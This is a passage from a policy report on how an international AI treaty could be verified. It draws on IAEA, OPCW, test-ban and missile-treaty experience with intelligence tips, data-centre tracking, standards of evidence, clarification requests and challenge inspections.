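Between 2012 and 2014, IAEA members argued openly about how far the agency should rely on outside information. Under its older approach, inspectors did much the same checks at every facility of a given type. Under the newer state-level approach, the agency considers a country's nuclear programme as a whole and concentrates inspections on the most plausible ways that country could obtain material for a bomb. Two countries with identical reactors might therefore receive different numbers of inspections.

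Russia led the objections, arguing that the approach replaced objective rules with the secretariat's own judgement, and that governments could use their intelligence services to steer inspectors towards countries they disliked. Others, including Iran, Brazil and Argentina, also had doubts. The concern about intelligence services was reasonable, since only a few countries can gather much intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, and those countries have rivals. A government had also given the agency the forged Niger documents.

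The agency's General Conference asked for an explanation of the approach in September 2012, and the secretariat responded with reports in August 2013 and August 2014. It said that the approach gave inspectors no new rights and that each state's existing agreements still set the limits of their access. The second report also listed six factors for adapting inspections to a country, including the country's nuclear facilities and technical abilities, its cooperation with the agency and the agency's past experience there. Governments could hold the secretariat to this list, although a factor such as cooperation still leaves room for judgement.

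Barletta and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the agency made only limited use of information from third parties and corroborated it independently. A later case shows how such corroboration can work. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a Tehran warehouse. The agency's director general replied that it took no information at face value. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Because the finding rested on the agency's own samples, it did not depend on trusting Israel, an adversary of Iran.

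Critics had also complained that some of the agency's offices held vital information so tightly that nobody could assess a country as a whole, according to a report excerpted on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2010).

An AI treaty body would face the Russian objection immediately, because the United States and China would be the main sources of intelligence on each other. It could let a government's tip start an inquiry but require separate evidence before any finding. It should also record where each tip came from, so that two allies passing on the same intercepted message do not count as two sources.

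### A public database for AI

Krawec proposes an "OSIS for AI", a public database of model releases, research papers, company disclosures, patents, social media posts and shipping records for computing hardware. Each entry would have tags for country, company, model and type of hardware. She rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, though she accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

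The proposal is sound as a first step, but a high feasibility rating is little indication of how much the database would contribute to verification. OSIS is useful largely because the IAEA can compare its contents with confidential declarations and inspection results. Reviewers of an AI database would have no such records until governments agreed to require them. In the meantime, the database could build up a historical record for later use. If a company later declared that it had opened a site in 2028, reviewers could search the database for construction notices and job advertisements from 2026.

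Making the database public would let outsiders correct mistakes, but it would also show a cheat what investigators already knew. The IAEA avoids that risk by keeping OSIS internal. Krawec includes leaked files among the possible contents, and publishing these could expose trade secrets or identify an employee. A sensible compromise would be to publish ordinary sources, labeled to show whether anyone has authenticated them, and have a small team check leaks in private.

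### Tracking data centres from public records

Public tracking of data centres has advanced further than Krawec's database. Epoch AI combines satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate how much power the largest sites can use. Cooling equipment on a roof gives one estimate, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Generator permits give another, sometimes before construction starts.

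A case from Memphis, Tennessee, shows why it helps to compare permits with images. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. The company had applied for a permit for 15, and the city's mayor said that only 15 were running. Thermal images from an aircraft showed 33 turbines giving off heat. The group was able to test the mayor's statement within weeks, without access to the site.

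The same methods reveal very little about what the chips compute. Suppose a permit lists 40 backup generators of 2.5 megawatts each, and a fifth of them are spares. The site can then use about 80 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio given earlier for a 10-megawatt site. If the chips run at half their peak FP8 speed, the time needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP is:

10²⁷ / (80,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

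The site could complete two such training runs in a year or spend the whole year answering customers' questions, with the same permits and cooling equipment. A run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about three and a half hours, so a satellite that photographs the site once a day would probably miss it, even if the run changed something visible from outside. The operator could halve both times without changing the building by installing newer chips that do twice as much computation per watt.

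Coverage is also uneven between countries. Many American local governments publish permits and hold public hearings, so a public database would probably describe American sites in more detail than Chinese ones. A reader could mistake this difference in openness for a difference in computing power. Even in the United States, developers sometimes apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and a company that rents space in an existing building may not need a new permit.

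A treaty could make public tracking more reliable by limiting concealment. In their 1972 agreement on strategic arms, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to deliberately hide weapons from each other's satellites, and Podvig and Eveleth note that later treaties between Washington and Moscow kept this obligation. An AI agreement could similarly forbid operators to disguise cooling equipment and require governments to publish the power capacity of every large site. Companies could still keep their server rooms private, but putting a false roof over a large data centre's chillers would itself be a violation, and anyone with a commercial satellite image might be able to report it.

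## From evidence to a finding

A building permit, a power reading and a company's declaration can all be accurate and still leave open whether the company broke a rule. Someone has to compare them, judge how much weight each deserves and say how confident they are in the conclusion. The IAEA has long done this for whole countries, and the OPCW has done it for individual chemical attacks.

### How the IAEA evaluates a state

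According to Krawec, the IAEA's annual review of each state's nuclear programme draws on three streams of information: what the state reports about itself, the results of the agency's inspections and other fieldwork, and everything else. The last stream includes open sources, the agency's databases and governments' information about one another.

In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about five samples and 15 images per state, few enough for people to study closely.

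According to IAEA training slides, the agency's board decided in 1995 that the checks should cover both the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if the listed material is as described, and complete if the list leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what a state shows them, but to test completeness they have to look for contradictions between the streams.

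For example, North Korea said in its first declaration, in 1992, that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite pictures showed what looked like hidden waste stores. The samples alone would have proved only that North Korea had plutonium, which it admitted, but comparing them with the declaration suggested that it had more than it had reported.

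A State Evaluation Group does this work for each country. According to an IAEA chart, a country officer leads the group, which has roughly two to five members from the inspection divisions and one or two from information management. Laboratory and equipment specialists join when needed. Inspectors therefore work alongside the analysts who read open sources, which should reduce the old problem of offices withholding information from one another.

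The group writes an annual report, and a committee from across the safeguards department reviews it. This outside review matters because people who have followed one country for years can become attached to their first impression of it.

The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists what staff must do before the agency reaches a conclusion. They must carry out enough checks, evaluate all the relevant information, address any anomalies or inconsistencies they find, and judge whether any remaining signs amount to a concern.

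### Graded conclusions

The agency reports its conclusions to the board every year, and the wording depends on how much it could check. The figures for 2025 come from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the annual statement by the Egyptian news site El Balad. EU (2026) remarks to the board give the same numbers for the first two groups.

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
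|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and an additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards and an additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards without an additional protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards, with an outdated exemption for states that have little or no nuclear material | 11 | None |
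| Iran | 1 | None for material previously declared at several facilities |
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| States with agreements on specific items, such as India and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

When the IAEA gives a state a weaker conclusion, it is not accusing that state of wrongdoing. It could not give Ukraine the strongest conclusion because the war keeps inspectors from some of the country's declared nuclear material, but it found no sign of a proliferation concern there. The IAEA explains that the outdated exemption that the 11 states still have suspends both their duty to submit a first report on their nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect. This leaves staff with almost nothing on which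 to base a conclusion.

Iran's case is far more serious. In November 2026 the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This wording is easy to misread as a finding that Iran had diverted uranium. Inspectors have not returned to the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and they do not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Before the bombing Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September without a finding that any of this uranium had gone into a weapon.

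An AI treaty body could grade its conclusions in the same way. It might be able to conclude that a country's declared chips did only permitted work, years before it could conclude that the country had no undeclared chips. With only one grade, it would have to claim too much or withhold a useful assurance. It should also publish the reason for any missing conclusion, so that readers can tell a country that refuses access from one where a war prevents it.

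### The OPCW's two investigations

After chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW had to establish what had happened in a particular place on a particular day. It divided the work between two bodies. The Fact-Finding Mission, which began in 2014, determines whether a chemical weapon was used or likely used. The Investigation and Identification Team then identifies the perpetrators in cases where the mission has found use or likely use, as Israel National News explains. Member states created the team in 2018, after Russia blocked the renewal of an earlier joint investigation with the UN.

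Digital evidence is more useful to the mission, which asks whether chemical weapons were used, than to the team, which asks who used them. Revill and colleagues note that YouTube videos gave many observers their first sign of the attack on Ghouta in August 2013, but several accounts of who was responsible followed. The mission has used open-source data to plan its work and to compare with other evidence. Participants at the UN workshop that Revill and colleagues describe pointed out that investigators may need sensitive information about the chain of command or how the weapon was made to name a perpetrator.

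The team's first report, OPCW (2020), lists interviews, samples, the remains of munitions and advice from forensic institutes among its evidence. For the 2018 attack on Douma, the team also used satellite images and computer simulations of how the gas spread and the cylinders fell. The findings can be very specific. A report on an attack in Kafr Zeita, OPCW (2026), identifies the helicopter's air base and the force that controlled it.

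The team bases its findings on "reasonable grounds", a standard it describes as usual for international fact-finding bodies. The phrase generally means that the evidence would lead a reasonable and careful person to believe the event took place, even if some doubt remains. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, but a finding that meets it can still have severe consequences. With the 2020 report, the OPCW's secretariat formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons for the first time, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

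### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in the Syrian town of Douma, which rebels held and government forces were attacking. In March 2019 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

The team named the Syrian air force in January 2023. Its report, OPCW (2023), found that one yellow cylinder ruptured on the roof of a three-storey building and released chlorine that killed 43 named people. Another cylinder broke through the roof of an uninhabited building and leaked slowly.

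Critics say the OPCW suppressed evidence that pointed the other way. Their case began with internal documents that leaked in 2019. In an engineering assessment, one OPCW inspector judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. Another inspector complained that managers had removed doubts about the chemical evidence from a draft report. Critics also argued that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson considers the 2023 report a further attempt at a cover-up.

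The OPCW replied that the engineering assessment concerned who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that the mission had consulted independent experts. An OPCW inquiry published in February 2020 concluded that the two inspectors had incomplete information because much of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. According to OPCW (2023), the team in the 2023 investigation tested several scenarios against the evidence with help from outside experts.

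The OPCW has the stronger case on the facts. The later investigation lasted two years, considered rival explanations and drew on more kinds of evidence than the leaked assessment. Disagreement between engineers is normal in an investigation and does not prove a cover-up.

But the critics exposed a weakness in how the OPCW handled dissent. The public learned about the disagreement from a leak, so the organisation seemed to be hiding it. The division of mandates made matters worse. Evidence about whether the cylinders had fallen from the air bore on both bodies' questions, because only the government's side was flying helicopters over Douma. An AI treaty body should publish serious disagreements among its staff and explain why it prefers one view. It should not exclude evidence because it also bears on another team's question.

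### How sure a reviewer has to be

Different bodies require different amounts of evidence. The table compares five standards and the drawbacks of using each where a stricter or looser one would fit better.

| Standard | Typical use | Cost if it is too low for the purpose | Cost if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexplained inconsistency | Treaty staff asking a state for an explanation | Staff spend their time on clerical errors | Evidence disappears before anyone asks |
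| Reasonable grounds to believe | OPCW investigators; UN commissions of inquiry; arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court | Investigators name the wrong government | A party that blocks access can prevent any finding |
| Balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | Civil courts in many countries | Nearly half of the close cases could be wrong | Well-supported claims fail |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The International Court of Justice, for charges of exceptional gravity | A state wrongly bears the blame for a grave crime | A state escapes blame by withholding documents |
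| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | Innocent people go to prison | Guilty people go free |

The right standard depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the harm from accusing an innocent party and M the harm from missing a violation. If p is the probability that a violation took place, a finding does more good than harm on average when:

p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is four times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 80%. If a missed violation is nine times as harmful, it falls to 10%. Nobody can measure F and M precisely, but the formula shows why one body may need several standards. A request for an explanation does little harm to an innocent company, so a treaty body can send one on weak evidence. A public finding that a government trained a forbidden model could end the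 treaty, so it should require much stronger evidence.

### Counting one source twice

Even a well-chosen standard fails if reviewers misjudge how strong their evidence is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a data centre is breaking the rules. The figure is low because violations are rare, which is also why most automatic alerts are false. Two sources now report a violation, and each report is 20 times as likely if there is a violation as if there is not.

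The easiest way to combine them is with odds, which are the chance of a violation divided by the chance of no violation. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by 20:

(1 / 99) × 20 × 20 ≈ 4.04

Odds of 4.04 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.04 / 5.04, or about 80%. That just passes the threshold for a body that considers a false accusation four times as harmful as a missed violation.

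Now suppose the second source merely repeated the first. It would have made its report whether or not the first was correct, so it multiplies the odds by 1:

(1 / 99) × 20 × 1 ≈ 0.20

The probability is then 0.20 / 1.20, or about 17%. Reviewers who missed the connection would publish a finding that is probably wrong, even though they had calculated each report's value correctly.

Most real sources fall in between. Two analysts might reach their conclusions separately but study the same satellite image. If, given the first report, the second is three times as likely when there is a violation as when there isn't, the probability of a violation is about 38%. Reviewers should therefore ask how much a new report adds to the evidence they already have, which can be much less than it would add on its own.

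The factor of 20 is also reliable only if the reviewers have considered the plausible innocent explanations. In the 1980s the US government claimed that a yellow substance found in Southeast Asia was a chemical warfare agent. Revill and colleagues recall that academics developed a compelling alternative explanation, that the substance was the droppings of Asian honey bees. A reviewer who had not considered bee droppings would have overestimated how strongly yellow spots on leaves indicated an attack.

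### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. UN inspectors returned to the country the following month after four years away.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, reported better cooperation but many open questions, and said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, and gave disarming Iraq as one of their aims. American investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

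Part of the American error was counting one source many times. Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who produced about a hundred reports through German intelligence. The reports were consistent because he had made up the story behind them. American intelligence officers did not question him themselves before the war.

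Inspectors and American analysts also treated gaps in Iraq's accounting differently. Iraq could not account for some of the chemical and biological material it had once had. Inspectors listed this material as unaccounted for and asked for records, while American analysts were more inclined to assume that Iraq still had it. Their suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's history of deception, but Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping good records.

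Physical access helped inspectors correct mistakes. American analysts believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, although experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. IAEA inspectors examined similar tubes and the factory where Iraq made artillery rockets, and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

Inspectors have been wrong too. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Revill and colleagues note that, at least historically, actors other than the agency detected the significant violations of full safeguards agreements. In early 2003, however, the inspectors' results should have lowered confidence in the original intelligence, but governments already committed to it gave them too little weight.

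### Who should assess AI evidence

A database of arms control agreements from researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre shows who has done such work. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) and *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) both analyse 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Who inspects | Two-party agreements (61 mechanisms) | Agreements with more parties (38 mechanisms) |
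|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An institution, either new or existing | 5% | 47% |

Institutions are also responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for checking a suspected violation, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues see this as a sign that institutional credibility matters most when states are in conflict. The figures fit that explanation, but they show what treaties provide for, not how well the arrangements worked. Negotiators may have chosen institutions simply because a hundred governments cannot easily inspect one another.

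Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for AI, modelled on the OPCW but with continuous monitoring like the CTBTO's. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and prepare for an international body later. Starting with governments is more realistic, since they already test frontier models and there is no treaty for an inspectorate to enforce. But a government may be reluctant to find fault with its own leading company, so a rival government will want its own experts to see the evidence.

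The right assessors also depend on the question. An engineer can check chip records and power readings, but finding out who ordered a run on rented chips takes investigators who can follow contracts and payments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI body might also have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. Many older inspection procedures only had to establish whether a banned item was present. Judging danger takes specialists in cybersecurity or biology as well as in AI, and leaves more room for honest disagreement.

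Such people are expensive to employ. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 40 specialists $500,000 each instead of $130,000 would add about $15 million a year. Governments that consider frontier AI a serious danger could easily afford that, but they would have to accept a body that pays its engineers far more than other international officials earn.

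Keeping experts is a separate problem. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a loss of expertise. They also expect AI inspection methods to need constant revision, because the technology changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. Revising the methods would be harder for a body that regularly dismissed its most experienced staff.

The treaty body would not need highly paid AI engineers for every task. Accountants can check chip inventories, and electrical engineers can interpret power readings. National AI institutes could lend specialists for a few years, and the body could hire outside experts for a particular case, as the OPCW did for Douma. These arrangements cost less than a large permanent staff, but they create conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from a government may hesitate to contradict it, and one who hopes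 to work for an AI company may judge that company too leniently. The body would have to keep such people off cases involving their past or likely future employers, which could be difficult when only a few companies train the most capable models.

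## Clarification requests and inspections on demand

Assessors sometimes cannot tell from their records whether a party has complied. For example, a data centre's power use may not match its declaration, and only the operator may know whether the cause is a secret training run or a faulty meter. Treaties usually offer two ways to find out. A clarification request is a formal question to a party about a suspicious fact, with a deadline for the answer. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where another party suspects a violation. Governments have made few formal clarification requests, and they have never used the challenge inspections that the chemical weapons treaty offers.

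### How long a party has to answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a government that doubts another's compliance question it directly. The other government has ten days to provide enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information resolves it. Without the duty to explain, it could send a thousand pages and leave the questioning government to find the answer in them.

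A government can also send its question through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The council has 24 hours to forward the question, the other government has 10 days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on, so the exchange can take up to 12 days.

| Agreement | Time to answer | If the answer is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | More questions, a report by experts, a special council session; a special session of all members after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent |
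| Nuclear test-ban treaty (not in force) | 48 hours | More questions, then a council meeting that can recommend measures |
| New START (expired in February 2026) | No fixed limit for resolving a question | More talks in a joint commission |

The test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2022) has much shorter deadlines. Even a question that goes through its council should get an answer within 96 hours. Speed matters because inspectors of a suspected test site look for aftershocks and radioactive gases, which fade. But preparations for clarification requests are limited. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports that officials began drafting guidelines and template letters for them in 2002 and shelved the work a year later.

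Under New START, American and Russian officials met privately in a Bilateral Consultative Commission, normally at least twice a year. Either side could raise a compliance question there, but neither could outvote the other. The commission handled practical matters well, such as the yearly exchange of data from missile test flights. It was less successful with a Russian complaint about submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers that the United States had converted and no longer counted under the treaty's limits. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible, and the two sides still disagreed when Russia called off the commission's session in November 2022.

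An operator can delete a log in seconds, so digital evidence can disappear faster than radioactive gas. An AI treaty should therefore require the operator to preserve all relevant records from the moment a clarification request arrives, and treat any later gap in them as a breach. A very short deadline for the answer would not prevent deletion, and with the records preserved, the party could have enough time to prepare a proper answer.

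### When quiet talks help and when they delay

In 2003, Britain told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had raised a number of doubts about their declarations, always informally and in confidence. Some governments had responded by correcting their declarations or inviting British officials to visit the plant in question. Other doubts remained unresolved because accurate records of past activities no longer existed.

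Confidentiality helped because a government could correct a mistake without a public accusation. It can also help before a violation. Chalmers and Wingo write that discreet American approaches in the 1990s encouraged India to delay a nuclear test for a time. They add that such successes are hard to study because they depend on staying private. The public record therefore probably makes clarification look less effective than it is.

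But a party can also use private talks to gain time, because outsiders can't see whether it is answering the questions. In 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to a series of site visits to settle doubts about the former Soviet biological weapons programme. The arrangement had collapsed by 1995, amid unanswered questions and Russian counter-accusations. The questioner can reasonably judge the talks by whether each round produces a new fact that someone can check. If several rounds produce none, a formal request at least sets a deadline and creates a record.

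Formal requests have a poor record too. After the OPCW confirmed that a nerve agent from the Novichok group had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 states used the chemical treaty's clarification procedure to ask what Russia had done to investigate. They did not ask directly whether the Russian state was responsible. This approach gave Russia a chance to disown the attack. Instead, Russia questioned whether Novichok had been involved, published confidential letters and sent its own questions about Navalny's treatment in Germany.

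In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked Russia more bluntly whether it had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia said no and again replied with a request of its own. Neither exchange had resolved anything by May 2024. The wording of the question mattered less than the fact that nobody could check the answer.

Formal requests also allow a party to flood the others with material. In 2022 Russia called a meeting of the parties to the ban on biological weapons to discuss American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. It submitted 23 working papers, 13 of which were versions of its original questions, and 184 pages of scanned documents. Some of the evidence it had sent the United States beforehand was too blurred to read. The 89 parties that attended reached no consensus. Chalmers and Wingo warn that so much information can overwhelm governments with few staff, which may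 then accept forgeries or doubt genuine documents.

The same could easily happen with AI if a party answered a question about one training run with millions of log entries. The chemical treaty's duty to explain an answer would help, and the questioner should have a similar duty. Each request should name the rule in doubt and the evidence behind the request, and the secretariat should be able to return a request that names neither. Chalmers and Wingo also think a neutral technical finding can attract support. The Navalny request, backed by an OPCW laboratory result, had 45 sponsors, while the riot-control request had seven.

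### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that for 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later suspected that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the treaty, it could ask questions but had no right to inspect.

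American officials first raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. They later said they had given Russia the coordinates of test flights, the names of companies that developed and built the missile, and the Russian designation of its launch vehicle. Russia replied for years that it could not tell which missile they meant. In late 2017 an American official publicly named it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the limit.

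The treaty had a forum for such questions, the Special Verification Commission, which met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years and again in December 2017. By the US government's count, its officials raised the violation more than 30 times in all. Meanwhile Russia finished testing the missile and began to deploy it, so it gained militarily from the delay.

The US director of national intelligence explained the charge in more detail in November 2018. He said Russia had tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had also tested the missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land. Each kind of test could look lawful on its own, so the case depended on showing that both involved the same missile.

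Tracking data from the flights might have proved this publicly, but it could also have revealed what American sensors can detect. The coordinates were a compromise that worked only for Russia, which knew what had happened at those places and could see that the United States knew too. A third government had no way to check. Chalmers and Wingo describe the same problem for the test-ban treaty, where a state may be unable to share secret evidence, and other states may not understand or trust what it does share.

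NATO's members backed the American charge in December 2018. Many of them relied on American intelligence, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been. The Dutch government said its own information confirmed the violation, which was stronger evidence.

In January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and the missile's container and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, but the United States did not attend. A display on the ground could not establish the missile's range, although a detailed technical inspection might have narrowed the disagreement. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The two governments never agreed on reciprocal visits, which might have tested both complaints.

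The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Physical evidence appeared much later. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia was firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

Six years of talks produced one clear result, Russia's admission that the missile existed. The admission followed the disclosure of a specific name, which suggests that one detail the accused cannot easily deny may achieve more than many general accusations. An AI treaty should let a party use secret intelligence to choose specific questions, such as about a particular building on a particular date, without having to publish the intelligence.

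### Who can stop an inspection

Both the chemical treaty and the test-ban treaty let a state demand an inspection of another, but their voting rules are almost opposites.

| Rule | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sites | Any facility or location under a member's control | Any area where a nuclear explosion may have taken place |
| Council's role | Can stop the inspection within 12 hours, by three-quarters of all members | Must approve the inspection within 96 hours, with at least 30 of 51 votes |
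| Minimum notice before inspectors arrive | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Possible penalty for an abusive request | The requesting state pays some of the costs | The requesting state pays for preparations, or temporarily loses its right to request inspections or to sit on the council |

Blocking an inspection under the chemical treaty takes three-quarters of the OPCW council's 41 members, or 31 votes. Eleven members can therefore prevent a block by voting for the inspection, abstaining or being absent. The test-ban council needs 30 votes to approve an inspection, so 22 members can prevent one by voting against it, abstaining or being absent, which leaves only 29 votes. Abstaining or being absent therefore helps the accuser under the chemical treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty.

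Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote. To protect the inspected state, inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work.

An inspection under the test-ban treaty is hard to start but easier to continue. Chalmers and Wingo cite a concession by the US National Academy of Sciences that the council might demand so much evidence that it never approves an inspection. The inspection team reports within 25 days, and its work continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. The team can stay for 60 days and ask for up to 70 more. No state can request an inspection yet because the treaty is not in force.

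The negotiators also disagreed about whether a state should have to ask for clarification before requesting an inspection. Israel, India and Pakistan were among those that wanted to require this, while others feared that evidence would fade during the delay. Under the final text, the requesting state has to report the results of its questions or explain why it asked none. The compromise is sensible, although a council member looking for a reason to vote no could argue that the state should have asked more questions.

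The chemical rule is the better model for AI. Majorities are hard to assemble quickly, and a large country with many trading partners could probably find 22 governments willing to abstain.

### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection without waiting for a state to make an accusation. In February 1993 its director general, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for access to two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear centre that were suspected of storing waste from undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

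Later that month the agency's board saw American satellite images of the sites and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but put off full inspections for years, and the agency never carried out the special inspection of the two sites.

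The request failed to get inspectors in, but it allowed the board to act. Within seven weeks the board had a clear breach to report, because North Korea had refused access it was obliged to give, and the board did not have to prove where any plutonium had gone. The board also avoided the problem the United States later had with the 9M729, because Washington was willing to show its satellite pictures to the other governments.

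### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the chemical treaty. Yet no government has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

An accuser takes a serious risk. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site holds banned weapons, and that inspectors would find proof in half of the cases where the weapons exist, because the owner may move or hide them. The chance that the inspection finds anything is:

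0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

The inspection will probably find nothing even though the suspicion is well founded. If it does find nothing, the chance that the site held weapons is still 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%, but most people will think the accuser was wrong. The accused can cite the inspection as proof of innocence, and other governments may hesitate to support the next request.

Governments also have less confrontational options. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the United States has raised its concerns about Iran and Myanmar informally and in public, but has not used even the clarification procedure against them. In Syria's case, the OPCW council used other powers to demand a full declaration. Britain responded to the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury with sanctions and expulsions. An inspection would have required Britain to name a site, and a small amount of nerve agent could be almost anywhere.

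Some governments are reluctant to be inspected themselves. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception. A country that reserves the right to refuse inspections is in a weak position to demand them in other countries.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments do not request inspections when a great power protects the violator. They cite no cases, though Syria, which Russia protected, fits the argument. Under the chemical treaty's voting rule, an ally would need 31 votes to stop the inspection team, but it could still punish the accuser, for example through trade. The argument also doesn't cover suspects without such protection.

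The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, in which case the procedure has been useful even though no one has requested an inspection. But it did not deter Libya, which kept part of its chemical stockpile secret until a new government declared it in 2011.

### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system in which inspections could start without anyone making an accusation. A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and any readings that companies volunteer. An unexplained anomaly in computing would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and the largest facilities would also receive routine visits.

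If visits were automatic, a small country would not have to risk its trade with a large one by requesting an inspection, and nobody would have to reveal an intelligence source to justify the request. If such visits became common, they would also carry less stigma, so an inspection that found nothing would not embarrass anyone.

The test-ban treaty has a worldwide sensor network, but a detection doesn't automatically trigger an inspection, which only a government can request. The treaty's signal is also simpler to interpret than an AI agreement's would be, because very few innocent activities resemble a nuclear explosion, while many resemble AI training.

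False alarms are therefore a serious obstacle. Even with a good second check, the example system of 1,000 data centres described earlier would produce about 20 alerts a year, all but one or two of them false. An inspectorate might manage 20 visits a year, but each one would interrupt a company's work and expose some of its secrets. How the triggers are calibrated would largely determine whether the system was tolerable, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that for later work.

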